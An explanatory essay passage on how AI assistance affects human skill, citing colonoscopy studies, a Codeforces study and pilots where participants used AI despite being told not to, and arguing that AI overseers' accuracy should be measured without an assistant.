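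The less experienced doctors already found polyps more often than the more experienced ones, and AI helped the less experienced group more, so the gap grew. They may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps, and their patients also differed from those of the more experienced doctors. A company that sorted its raters by years of experience could likewise misjudge which ones are weaker, so it should measure their accuracy without AI.

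Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI might temporarily change how doctors look at the screen without destroying their skill. If so, giving overseers occasional days without an assistant may not keep them sharp, since the Polish doctors already had such days.

### Testing people without the assistant

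A company that measures only assisted work can easily overlook these problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on everyday AI use far more readily capture people applying existing skills than people learning new ones.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied this problem among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website that doesn't prevent people from using AI. Programmers who have learned from AI and those who have let it do the practice can submit equally good work there. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit programmers who learned from AI and screen out those who let it do the practice.

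An unaided test could do the same for overseers, but asking people not to use AI isn't enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the online workers supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25% of a new group still did. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people weren't using AI.
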